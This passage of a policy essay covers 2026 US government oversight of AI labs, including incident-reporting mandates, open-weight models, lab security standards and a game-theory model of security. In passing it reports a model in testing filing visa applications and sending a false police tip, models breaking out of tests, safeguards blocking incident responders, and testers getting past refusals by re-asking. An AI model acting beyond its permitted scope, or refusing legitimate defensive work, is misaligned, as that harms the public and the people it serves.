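Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that only the framework's test thresholds are classified. Officials have a plausible reason to keep those secret, since publishing them could help a rival or let a developer train a model to score just below them. The White House could still publish the rest of the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that wants it to, and notes that most open-source developers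 never got a preview.

In October Conner called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. He asked which models it covers, who may read it and whether a lab that takes part can still share models with other governments, which matters to Britain's AISI. His label would be wrong if a lab turned down a review, released its model and suffered no consequences. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told 高 that a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides its model is a security risk, and the June letter makes her claim plausible.

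### A duty to report incidents

The administration still described its approach as voluntary in late September. On September 29, Trump signed another order, and six companies jointly committed to independent audits and strong internal controls. Duball saw this as a continuation of self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the choice to work with companies instead of regulating them.

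Ten days later, the government declared part of the arrangement compulsory. Anthropic had told officials that during testing one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. Nobody processed them, and the model did not hack anything. Another incident involved a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. On October 9, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told all AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately and repair the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders wrote in a statement published in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

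The leaders cited a memorandum of understanding with the labs and the government's responsibility to protect its systems, but no statute. They named no penalty. They also did not define "incident", so a company might report anything from every odd result to almost nothing, depending on how careful it is.

Anthropic's disclosure prompted both the duty and a public scolding, which could lead other companies to look less hard for incidents. Perhaps because it saw this risk, the task force urged agencies in November to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. That would be a sensible correction, but it also means the terms changed again within weeks.

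Critics can also point to the task force's membership. Emil Michael, one of its co-chairs, wrote the March memo that described Anthropic as hostile. He may well treat the company fairly, but a lab that has to report its failures to an official it has fought in court will wonder how he might use them.

### What critics and defenders make of the record

Critics say officials have acted at their own discretion, often in secret and repeatedly against one company, Anthropic. It was the target of the designation and the export letter, and its disclosure prompted the October statement. The industry group CCIA warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling leaves other contractors unsure what now counts as a supply chain risk.

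Defenders of the government's actions argue that officials faced a real emergency with laws written for other problems. Mythos could take over a simulated corporate network, and labs' own models were breaking out of their tests. Defenders also point out that the Commerce Department dropped its controls in under three weeks and that the October duty applied to every AI company. In their view, it is not extreme to require companies to report when their models defraud the government.

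The evidence that officials singled Anthropic out is strong in the Pentagon case, where the president called it a "radical left, woke company" as he announced the ban. It is weaker elsewhere, because Anthropic had released the models that worried Commerce and had reported its own incidents, and OpenAI also had to restrict a launch. But a company can't easily tell whether an order reflects a security problem or a grudge. An executive who has watched the Pentagon dispute may therefore hesitate to criticize the administration, even if no official intends a threat.

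These four cases are a small sample from one year and one administration. The sample is also biased, because the press reports quarrels but not useful threat briefings. The cases suggest that officials corrected errors fastest when many customers were complaining. They are less reassuring for a company that can rely only on the courts.

### Control without ownership

Some analysts use "soft nationalization" to describe a government gradually gaining control over a company's most important decisions without buying it. The government might gain this control through contracts, security clearances, export licenses and requests. Each step can look modest, so the public may never debate whether the state should run the industry.

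The phrase fits only parts of 2026. That summer, officials decided or influenced who could use Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, when some customers got them, and which Anthropic employees could work with the company's newest models. But the labs still set their own prices and research plans, and Anthropic sued the government and won in one court. A company under firm state control would find it much harder to do either.

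Security requirements could increase the government's power over AI labs. A lab at SL5 would probably depend on government help, which officials could threaten to withdraw in an unrelated dispute. This can happen under partnership as well as a mandate.

### Why distrust can lead to a mandate

None of the powers that officials used in 2026 came from an AI security law. Even if Congress passes nothing, a future secretary can still send another "is informed" letter or designate another supplier. Although distrust of government is usually an argument for laissez-faire, someone who fears arbitrary power might therefore prefer a statute that defines what the government may demand and forbids any other demands.

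Five Democratic senators made a version of this argument before the August meeting, asking the White House to replace shifting directives with transparent rules passed by Congress. Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI called for mandatory incident reporting along with "well-defined government response capabilities". Anthropic still supported mandates after the Pentagon designated it, publishing its own proposal for binding federal rules three months later, in June.

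The argument has a gap, because a new law adds to the government's powers unless it also removes or restricts old ones. Under an American AI Security Act that required model reviews, for example, Commerce could still impose export controls on a model that had passed. To satisfy a person who distrusts officials, Congress would have to make the new law the only way to restrict a lab on the grounds it covers, but presidents of both parties tend to resist giving up emergency powers. A skeptic who expects Congress to add new powers without limiting the old ones can reasonably keep opposing a mandate.

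### Limits that a law could include

The most basic limit on a lab security law is a narrow purpose. The law could confine officials to protecting models and methods from theft and sabotage, and forbid them to consider a company's politics or its refusal to sell to the government. The Pentagon case shows how precise the wording would have to be. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the D.C. Circuit relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading of the statute, although Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

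Published criteria would let a lab know in advance whether the law covers it and what it must do. RAND's security levels show that a standard can be public without exposing any particular lab's weaknesses. Officials could keep the details of their test break-ins secret and still publish the standard a lab must meet.

Judicial review is harder to design. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the law under which courts ordinarily review agencies, so Anthropic could have challenged Lutnick's June letter mainly on constitutional grounds. Judges also defer to the executive on national security and may be slow. One remedy is to make emergency orders expire quickly unless a judge extends them. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice". With a 14-day limit, it would have expired on June 26, and he would have had to show a judge his evidence to extend it.

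An expiry date for the whole law would force Congress to check how officials had behaved, but the law could lapse despite wide support, as the chemical plant program did. Short time limits on individual orders give much of the same protection with less risk of a lapse.

An independent agency, led by commissioners with fixed terms, could keep inspections out of the White House's control. This protection depends on how independent the agency is in practice. Congress set up the Federal Trade Commission on that model, but its chair now co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force.

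The Constitution may also limit what the government can require of AI companies. Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, wants courts to decide whether making, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression. If they ruled that it is, they would likely strike down a requirement to get permission before release. A requirement to secure model weights would probably be easier to defend, because it doesn't restrict a model's output or who may receive it. Some supporters of AI regulation worry that a ruling in favor of protection would also strike down mild rules that Ball favors.

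### The fear of concentrated power

Legal limits only work if someone can find out when officials break them. A lab that can withstand the best spies, including China's, would have to restrict who sees its models, what employees may say and which outsiders may visit. Those restrictions would also keep out journalists, academics and most of Congress. If the lab's models were strategically decisive, a few executives and officials could control them with little outside scrutiny. They might use the models to monitor political opponents, or secretly train them to obey one faction.

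Amodei raised a related fear in January 2026, when he called for a hard line against AI abuses within democracies. The Pentagon dispute then made that fear concrete. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance was purely contractual. The company could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the ban, so it might never have known if the government had broken the agreement inside a classified network. Anthropic could refuse to sign a new contract, but a lab that depended on the state for its security would find that harder.

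Weak security is a poor protection against this danger. If a foreign intelligence service can steal from a lab, an autocratic government may gain the same power, and it faces no courts or elections. Good internal security can also restrain the people in charge. If copying the weights or changing a model's training requires approval from two people and leaves a permanent record, a chief executive or a visiting official can't do either secretly.

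Much depends on separating the people who inspect a lab's security from the people who want to use its models. An inspector can test whether a lab's network is secure without running its models, and a law could give inspectors no right to run them. Inspector general staff with security clearances could look for abuses, and employees could have a protected way to report classified wrongdoing to Congress. The 2026 arrangement combines the two roles, because the NSA both evaluates new models and uses one of them for hacking. Someone who mainly fears concentrated power might therefore accept a compulsory SL4 standard checked by an independent agency, but still object to a voluntary program that gives intelligence services early access to every frontier model.

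## What openness is worth: measurements and cases

Even if officials never misused a security law, protecting a lab would keep things from people who could have put them to good use. Critics of mandates call this a loss of openness. The term covers three practices, and security measures affect each differently: companies publish model weights, researchers publish their methods, and people take what they know to new jobs and countries.

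| Security measure | Effect on published weights | Effect on published research | Effect on movement of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting copies of a lab's own weights | None on other labs' releases | Little | Little |
| Keeping training methods secret | Little | Large | Some, through limits on travel and talk |
| Security clearances or nationality rules | None | Little | Large |
| A ban on publishing frontier weights | Ends them at the frontier | Little | Little |

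Most of RAND's recommendations for weights belong in the first row. Anthropic can secure its own weights even though Amazon published those of its Ergo model on December 1, 2026. Openness is therefore a weak objection to guarding unreleased weights and a much stronger one to rules about methods and people.

A badly drafted mandate could still prevent developers from publishing weights, for example by requiring every frontier developer to keep its weights away from foreign spies. Congress could exempt models that a company chooses to release, but then the government could fine a lab for losing a model to a thief even though the lab could lawfully have posted the same model online. Supporters of a mandate therefore need a view on which models are too dangerous to publish, even if they only care about theft.

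Publishing weights also gives away less research than people often assume. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights. Few leading models meet that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its data.

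### How far open models trail closed ones

The value of guarding a model depends partly on how soon a rival could download one that is just as good. To estimate this delay, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not clearly better on an index that combines many benchmarks. On average, that date was four months earlier. The same method had given three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The test is lenient because an open model counts as caught up if it wins only 5% of simulated comparisons. If the open model had to score higher, the gap would be six months.

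Other researchers used different measures. CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, including two whose questions had not leaked into training data. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, both cover hacking skills. Mozilla used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to find when a closed model on the market had first matched each open model's score.

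| Who measured | Published | What they compared | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading US models | About 8 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 3 for the best open model, 6 for the best American one |

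The figures differ partly because each depends on how recently someone had released a strong open model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when the company published its weights on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared in the 29 days since.

The measured gap also depends on the test. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones, which may help explain why CAISI found a longer gap. The figures show no clear trend over time. The general gap Epoch AI measured grew slightly between its two studies, while AISI's gap for hacking shrank from the 6 to 10 months it found in 2025.

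### Why the size of the gap matters

A short gap weakens the case for strict secrecy in two ways. A thief gains less, since he could download something similar a few months later. Secrecy may also slow the lab enough to use up the lead it is supposed to protect. Suppose strict security slows a lab's progress by 10%, so that it loses 1.2 months of progress a year to rivals who keep their old pace. A three-month lead would be gone in two and a half years, while an eight-month lead would last almost seven.

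But this calculation assumes that secrecy doesn't slow the rivals. If they stay close by copying American models or learning American methods, better security could add more to the lead than it takes away. The lead depends partly on how well labs guard their work, so nobody can judge from its size alone whether that security is worthwhile.

In cybersecurity, even a gap of a few months can be valuable. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix their systems before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. If someone stole a new model on its first day and passed it around, defenders would lose all of that time.

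Unreleased models strengthen the case for secrecy, because all these measurements start from the day a closed model became public. If a lab finishes a model in January and starts selling it in July, and an equally good open model appears in October, the published gap is three months. But a spy who took the weights in January would be nine months ahead of anyone who waited for the open model. If the lab never released its model, the gap would not appear in any benchmark. Raschka warns that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI warns that leading labs do not always release their best models.

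The gap for unreleased models may now be growing. Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to find the encryption weaknesses they announced in December. If labs keep their strongest models to themselves for longer, public comparisons will make theft look less harmful than it is. But Chinese companies could also be holding back models, in which case the same comparisons overstate America's lead.

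### Kimi K3

The Chinese startup Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and said it would publish the weights by July 27. American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 then beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding, which is programming the parts of software that users see. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release.

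The first government tests of Kimi K3's hacking ability produced different results. CAISI (2026) and AISI tested the model on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choosing on the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. In The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. The evaluators called these results preliminary because they could run only a few of their tests.

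So a model can be close to the frontier in programming and far behind it in an ability that intelligence agencies want. In July, an American lab with a strong hacking model still had a capability that no one could download. But the lead was shorter than those averages suggest. Mythos Preview had taken over the whole simulated network in three of ten attempts that April. Kimi K3 did so in one of ten, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

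Moonshot released the weights on July 27 (Park, 2026, *Amodei Draws the Post-K3 Policy Line*). By then, some officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models, and technology firms had organized against a ban. The firms argued in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), that open weights give customers control over their data and keep them from depending on one provider. They acknowledged that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them, but answered that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot see. PPC Land counted 77 signatories.

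Anthropic did not sign. On the day of the Kimi K3 release, it published a statement by Dario Amodei saying that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than America has, and he thinks it matters little whether anyone publishes them. He wrote that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese military and security services. A ban on American companies using Chinese models would not affect such a model or stop criminals from using published ones.

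Instead, he asked for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also rejected the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears the opposite in biology, because a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

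Defenders of open release were not satisfied. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accused the company in his headline of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good". The same test could be harder on open models than on closed ones. If a closed model is found to be good at planning attacks, its developer can still sell it with monitoring and account bans. The developer of an open model cannot do either after release, so the same result could keep the model off the market. That may be the right outcome for a very dangerous model, but applying one test to everyone does not settle how much risk to accept.

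Commercial interests match these positions. Anthropic has released no open-weight models and competes with companies that do. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model. White House adviser David Sacks accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). OpenAI and Google are harder to classify. They mostly sell closed models but signed the letter after their absence drew attention, so they may have signed more because of public pressure than because they agreed with it. By September, Mozilla reported that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

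### When a defender could not use American models

Both sides could cite an investigation earlier that month by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, after OpenAI models breached its systems. Its staff first tried frontier models from commercial providers. Analyzing the logs meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and reported finishing in hours work that would usually have taken days.

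The case is good evidence that a defender may need a model that nobody else can switch off or restrict. A company that runs its own copy does not have to apply for an exemption in the middle of an emergency. Sacks argued that the case was a reason to loosen the restrictions on American models, because there was no point in limiting them on tasks that Chinese models would do anyway.

The Hugging Face case is weaker evidence against guarding frontier weights. Hugging Face needed a capable model without a gatekeeper, and GLM 5.2 was good enough even though it was four to seven months behind the frontier in AISI's tests of hacking skills. Hugging Face could have had such a model even if every American lab had been at SL5. A closed lab could also meet the need by approving trusted defenders in advance. Anthropic had already given selected companies access to Mythos, but such a program helps only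 those approved before an attack.

People also disagree about how far one success generalizes. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Hugging Face chief executive Clem Delangue as saying that systems able to stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI called this overstated, because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Hugging Face employs AI experts who could run a large model at short notice, but most hospitals don't, so they would depend on someone else to turn an open model into a usable product.

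### The added risk and the added benefit

The effect of an open release is what it lets people do that they could not do already. Attackers already have closed models, ordinary hacking tools and their own skills, so only the harm beyond what these allow counts against publication. Similarly, only the added benefits count in its favor, since many users of open models could pay for closed ones.

The clearest recent evidence of risk concerns software updates. Developers of open-source software often publish a security fix in their code before users receive it, which lets attackers study the fix and work out the flaw. An October study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM 5.3 could turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Skilled hackers could already do this, so the added risk is that more people can now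 afford to. Studies could settle the matter by comparing novices who have an open model with novices who have only a closed one that refuses such requests.

Low prices and weak safeguards both add to the risk. AISI estimated that a long hacking exercise cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

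The largest figure in circulation for the benefits of openness is an estimate, cited in IFP's 2025 advice to the White House, that open-source software has added $8.8 trillion in value for its users. Unlike that software, AI models are expensive to train and run, and outsiders cannot read them line by line to find hidden flaws. The estimate shows that free technical goods can be enormously valuable, but not how much of that value would carry over to open-weight AI.

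Mozilla cites a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who use a phone without a signal to diagnose disease in cassava plants. These models are small and far from the frontier, so a security law for frontier labs would not affect them.

Lower prices are the main benefit that depends on publishing something close to the frontier. Mozilla found that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on one index and cost 60% as much. Many small firms rely on these lower prices. Harry Godfrey, who leads an association of nearly 200 startups, said banning open models would be an "existential threat to hundreds of companies" (*Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*, 2026). That is a strong argument against a ban, but it is irrelevant to how well Anthropic or OpenAI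 should guard weights they were never going to publish.

IFP would keep models secure if they have dangerous abilities that favor attackers, and would support open release of the rest with prizes and free hosting. Deciding which group a model belongs to is difficult. A lab that withholds a model by mistake can release it later, but a lab that publishes one by mistake can't take back the weights.

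### What the law can still reach

Governments usually control dangerous technology by restricting its export. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints", because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. There seem to be three such points. Before training, a developer needs chips. Between training and release, the weights exist in a few places. If the company then sells access without publishing the weights, it can still check its customers.

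Lab security protects the second of these points. A ban on sending weights to China achieves little if Chinese spies can steal them, so supporters of export controls on models have a reason to support stronger defenses at labs. But neither policy would have stopped people from downloading Kimi K3, because its Chinese developer wanted to publish it. Only the chip controls could have made a difference, by making the model harder to train. Amodei thinks China cannot overtake American models without American chips, which is compatible with Chinese companies staying a few months behind.

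In January 2025 the Biden administration announced export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

A rule against publishing would also face a constitutional challenge. Under the First Amendment, courts are especially skeptical of laws that make people get permission before they speak. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued over export rules that required a license to publish encryption code. A federal appeals panel agreed with him in 1999 that the code was protected expression. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules.

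Weights are a harder case than source code because programmers write and read code to exchange ideas, while nobody can read a trillion numbers and understand what they express. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. In other areas, courts have required censors to decide quickly, go to a judge promptly and bear the burden of proof. Similar limits on an AI licensing office would also address some of the distrust that the export letter of June 2026 created.

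### Researchers and what they know

Security and openness conflict most directly over methods. A lab that publishes a training technique gives it to China, but also to universities, startups and safety researchers. In his own statement, Amodei cites research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might make open weights safer. Developers of open models can use that research only because the two companies published it. American engineers can also learn from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, which have described many of their methods in public reports.

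A lab could publish some of its research and keep the rest secret. For example, it could publish its work on detecting deception in models but not how it made training cheaper. The boundary will often be unclear, though, because a better understanding of how models work can help with both. A government reviewer who would be blamed for a leak but get no credit for a useful paper would probably keep too much secret.

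Methods also spread when engineers move between labs, as they regularly do. California, where most of the leading American labs have their headquarters, does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Even engineers who obey the law and take no files bring general know-how with them. This spreads good ideas, including ideas about security, but it limits how long any lab can keep a method to itself.

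Clearances and nationality rules would affect many of these people. The think tank MacroPolo studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that about 38% of the top-tier researchers at American institutions had gone to college in China and about 37% in the United States. These figures cover universities as well as companies, and where someone went to college is a poor guide to citizenship, since many foreign graduates have become US citizens. The figures still suggest that restricting jobs to US citizens could exclude a large share of the field.

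The effect depends heavily on who needs a clearance. A hypothetical lab with 500 researchers, 200 of them non-citizens, could lose two-fifths of its researchers if everyone who works on a frontier model needed a clearance. If only the 20 people who can copy the weights needed one, the lab could fill those jobs with citizens and lose nobody. The narrower rule is compatible with protecting weights, but much less so with protecting methods, because hundreds of people have to know them.

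The debate lacks a good estimate of how much hiring or research a lab would lose. Anthropic's foreign staff lost access to its newest models for two weeks in June under the Commerce Department's letter. Comparing their work before and during those weeks would be the closest thing to a direct test. Evidence from universities points to a real risk. The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States after the Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, and 61% said they had thought about leaving the country. Thinking about leaving is far from doing it, and prosecutions frighten people more than background checks do. But researchers who return to China take years of knowledge with them, so a rule meant to keep methods from China could send some there.

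IFP asks the government to help labs screen personnel and also to attract more of the world's best AI researchers. Judging each person by individual risk, as Khawam and Schnabel propose, would reconcile these aims better than a citizenship rule, provided the checks took weeks rather than a year.

### Evidence that would change minds

Someone who opposes a mandate because of openness can test that reason by considering a narrower one that requires SL4 protection for unreleased weights but leaves publication and hiring alone. If he still objects, his main concern is probably distrust of government or the cost of security. If he accepts it, the remaining disagreement is about methods and staff, and hiring data would help there. A lab that introduced individual vetting could record how many candidates withdrew, how long each check took and whether its foreign researchers left at a higher rate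 afterward.

Supporters of open weights should become more cautious if investigators trace serious attacks to open models and closed models would have refused to help. They should also give the Hugging Face case less weight if closed labs begin to approve legitimate defenders within an hour. Supporters of strict secrecy should soften their position if open models repeatedly match the labs' unreleased models within weeks on private tests, because there would be little left to steal. Labs could make that comparison possible by letting CAISI test each model on the day training ends, and by publishing the date and score once the model is on sale.

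## Who bears the cost of security: company policies, legal thresholds and a simple model

A lab might agree that it should guard its unreleased models but hold back because its rivals have not done the same. Security costs money and slows research, so the first lab to tighten it may fall behind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety policy with passages about competitors. These passages are the best documentary evidence of how far labs make their own protections depend on their rivals'.

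### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) matched the level of protection to a model's abilities. For example, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one year would need at least the "ASL-4" security standard, Anthropic's name for defenses against theft by states. The company described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

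A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. It would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how this exception grew. The first version of the policy, from 2023, allowed it only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor racing toward global catastrophe. The second version extended it to any rival that skipped equivalent protections.

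Version 3.0, released in February 2026, moved the condition from the footnote to the center of the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. SL4 appears only in the industry recommendations, for models that could replace the rare specialists who can design new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that automate or dramatically accelerate research in fields such as AI and weapons development. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong protections that it might weaken if rivals were lax, and now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

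Anthropic warned in its securities filing that it may soon meet its test for dramatic acceleration, which is much like the test that called for ASL-4 in 2025. Under version 3.4, the company would instead run "moonshot" research projects on security, keep central logs of its critical AI development, use AI to search those logs for threats, and publish a risk report that outsiders review. Those steps may well help, but a lab could complete all of them and still be unable to keep a foreign intelligence service from getting its weights.

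An appendix lists three promises that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no rival will soon match its highly capable model | Make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while the lead lasts |
| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed the rivals' protections overall, and delay until it does |
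| A rival adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

The appendix's list leaves out the case where close rivals have weak protections, which is roughly the current situation if the December security reviews are right about Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, but it does not promise to.

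In a post explaining the new version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had put its ASL-3 protections in place alone and at reasonable cost, but that the higher levels might be impossible without collective action. It cited as an example RAND's view that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. RAND's view is a better argument for partnership with the government than for waiting on competitors, since a lab with no competitors would need the same help.

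### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind wrote in version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that its own adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The company dropped that sentence from the overview of version 3.0, published in September 2025, but still argued there that its measures would protect society only if all relevant organizations provided similar protection.

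Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still makes security conditional on what other developers do. It recommends SL4 for models that can fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams, but adds that this "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". It also lets Google judge its security adequate if it matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models. If every lab used that test, they could all stay at SL2 and truthfully call their security adequate.

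Google DeepMind also weighs innovation when it recommends security levels. For models that greatly help with severe cyberattacks, it asks for only a strengthened form of SL2, although it accepts that well-resourced states might want these models. It expects defenders to adapt and thinks that higher security would hold back innovation too much. Google says its actual security may often exceed these levels. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the update an improvement but found that the framework still relied on the company's own judgment, with limited external accountability.

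OpenAI's version is in its Preparedness Framework, updated in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. The Decoder reported that the overall level of risk must not increase either. The clause covers safeguards in general, including those against misuse, so it is less direct evidence about theft than Anthropic's and Google's passages on SL4.

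In May, OpenAI (2026) released a separate document to deal with California and European law and kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. The company was rewriting the framework by August but still used it in September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra was the first model to meet the framework's critical threshold for hacking ability.

### Whether the clauses excuse delay

Critics think such clauses let each lab point to the least careful one. Fortune (2025) reported objections to OpenAI's sentence soon after it appeared, including one from Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute. Williams and Freund similarly worried that some of the eleven other companies with frameworks like Anthropic's might use its change as an excuse to weaken their own without adding anything in return.

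The reply is that stating a condition honestly is better than making a promise the company would break. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new policy but came to accept most of this argument. Under the old policy, Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or kept it on paper and used the footnote when the promise came due. The company also had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have triggered expensive protections or a pause. Williams and Freund still think that a company that blames a collective action problem should push hard for regulation. Anthropic partly did so a few months later, when it published its proposal for binding federal rules.

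The reply is convincing on honesty but weaker on the charge of delay. Two of Anthropic's promises to do more apply only when it has strong evidence about a competitor's protections, and Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell. Labs keep the details of their security secret, for good reason, so a lab could reach SL4 without its competitors having strong enough evidence to trigger a promise to match it. A trusted inspector who told each lab what level the others had reached would make such promises much more useful, even without the power to punish.

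### A model of two labs

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Two labs each earn 10. Security costs a lab 3, and a theft causes 5 in harm. A thief always steals from an unsecured lab and never gets into a secured one. If only one lab secures itself, it also loses some business to its rival, which gains the same amount.

The table shows what one lab ends up with in three cases. In case (a), a theft hurts only the lab that was robbed, and the loss of business is 1. In case (b), one lab's weakness costs both labs 5, perhaps because the thief uses the stolen model to compete with both, and the loss of business is still 1. A second theft adds no further harm. Case (c) is the same as case (b), except that the loss of business is 4.

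| Case | Both secure | It secures, rival does not | It does not, rival secures | Neither secures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Separate harm, loss of 1 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| (b) Shared harm, loss of 1 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| (c) Shared harm, loss of 4 | 7 | −2 | 9 | 5 |

In case (a), a lab whose rival is secure gets 7 by securing itself and 6 otherwise. If the rival is insecure, the lab gets 6 by securing itself and 5 otherwise. Securing is better either way, so both labs do it without any help. This is the world that supporters of laissez-faire describe.

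In case (b), a lab should secure itself if it expects its rival to, because 7 is more than 6. If it expects the rival not to, it should save its money, because 5 is more than 1. Both labs could end up secure or both insecure, depending on what each believes about the other. Securing has the higher expected payoff only if a lab is more than 80% sure that its rival will do the same. Partnership fits this case well because shared standards and outside checks can give each lab that confidence, and a lab that has it will secure itself without being threatened.

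In case (c), an unsecured lab gets 9 instead of 7 if its rival is secure, and 5 instead of −2 if its rival is not. So neither lab secures itself, and both get 5 when they could each have had 7. Telling a lab that its rival is secure doesn't solve this, because the lab still gains by staying unsecured. The labs need a rule that changes the payoffs, which is the argument for a mandate.

The fine in case (c) would have to exceed 7, though, to make securing a lab's best choice whatever its rival did. A fine of 3 would make securing worthwhile only for a lab that expected its rival to comply, so (c) would resemble (b). A subsidy can also be too small. If the government paid the full 3 that security costs, a lab with an insecure rival would still be better off insecure, because the subsidy would not cover the business it lost by securing.

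A mandate can be justified even without shared harm. If theft hurts only the robbed lab, but the first lab to add security loses 4 in business, the labs are again stuck at 5 each. In this model, neither lab adds security if the business lost by going first exceeds 2, which is the harm of a theft minus the cost of security.

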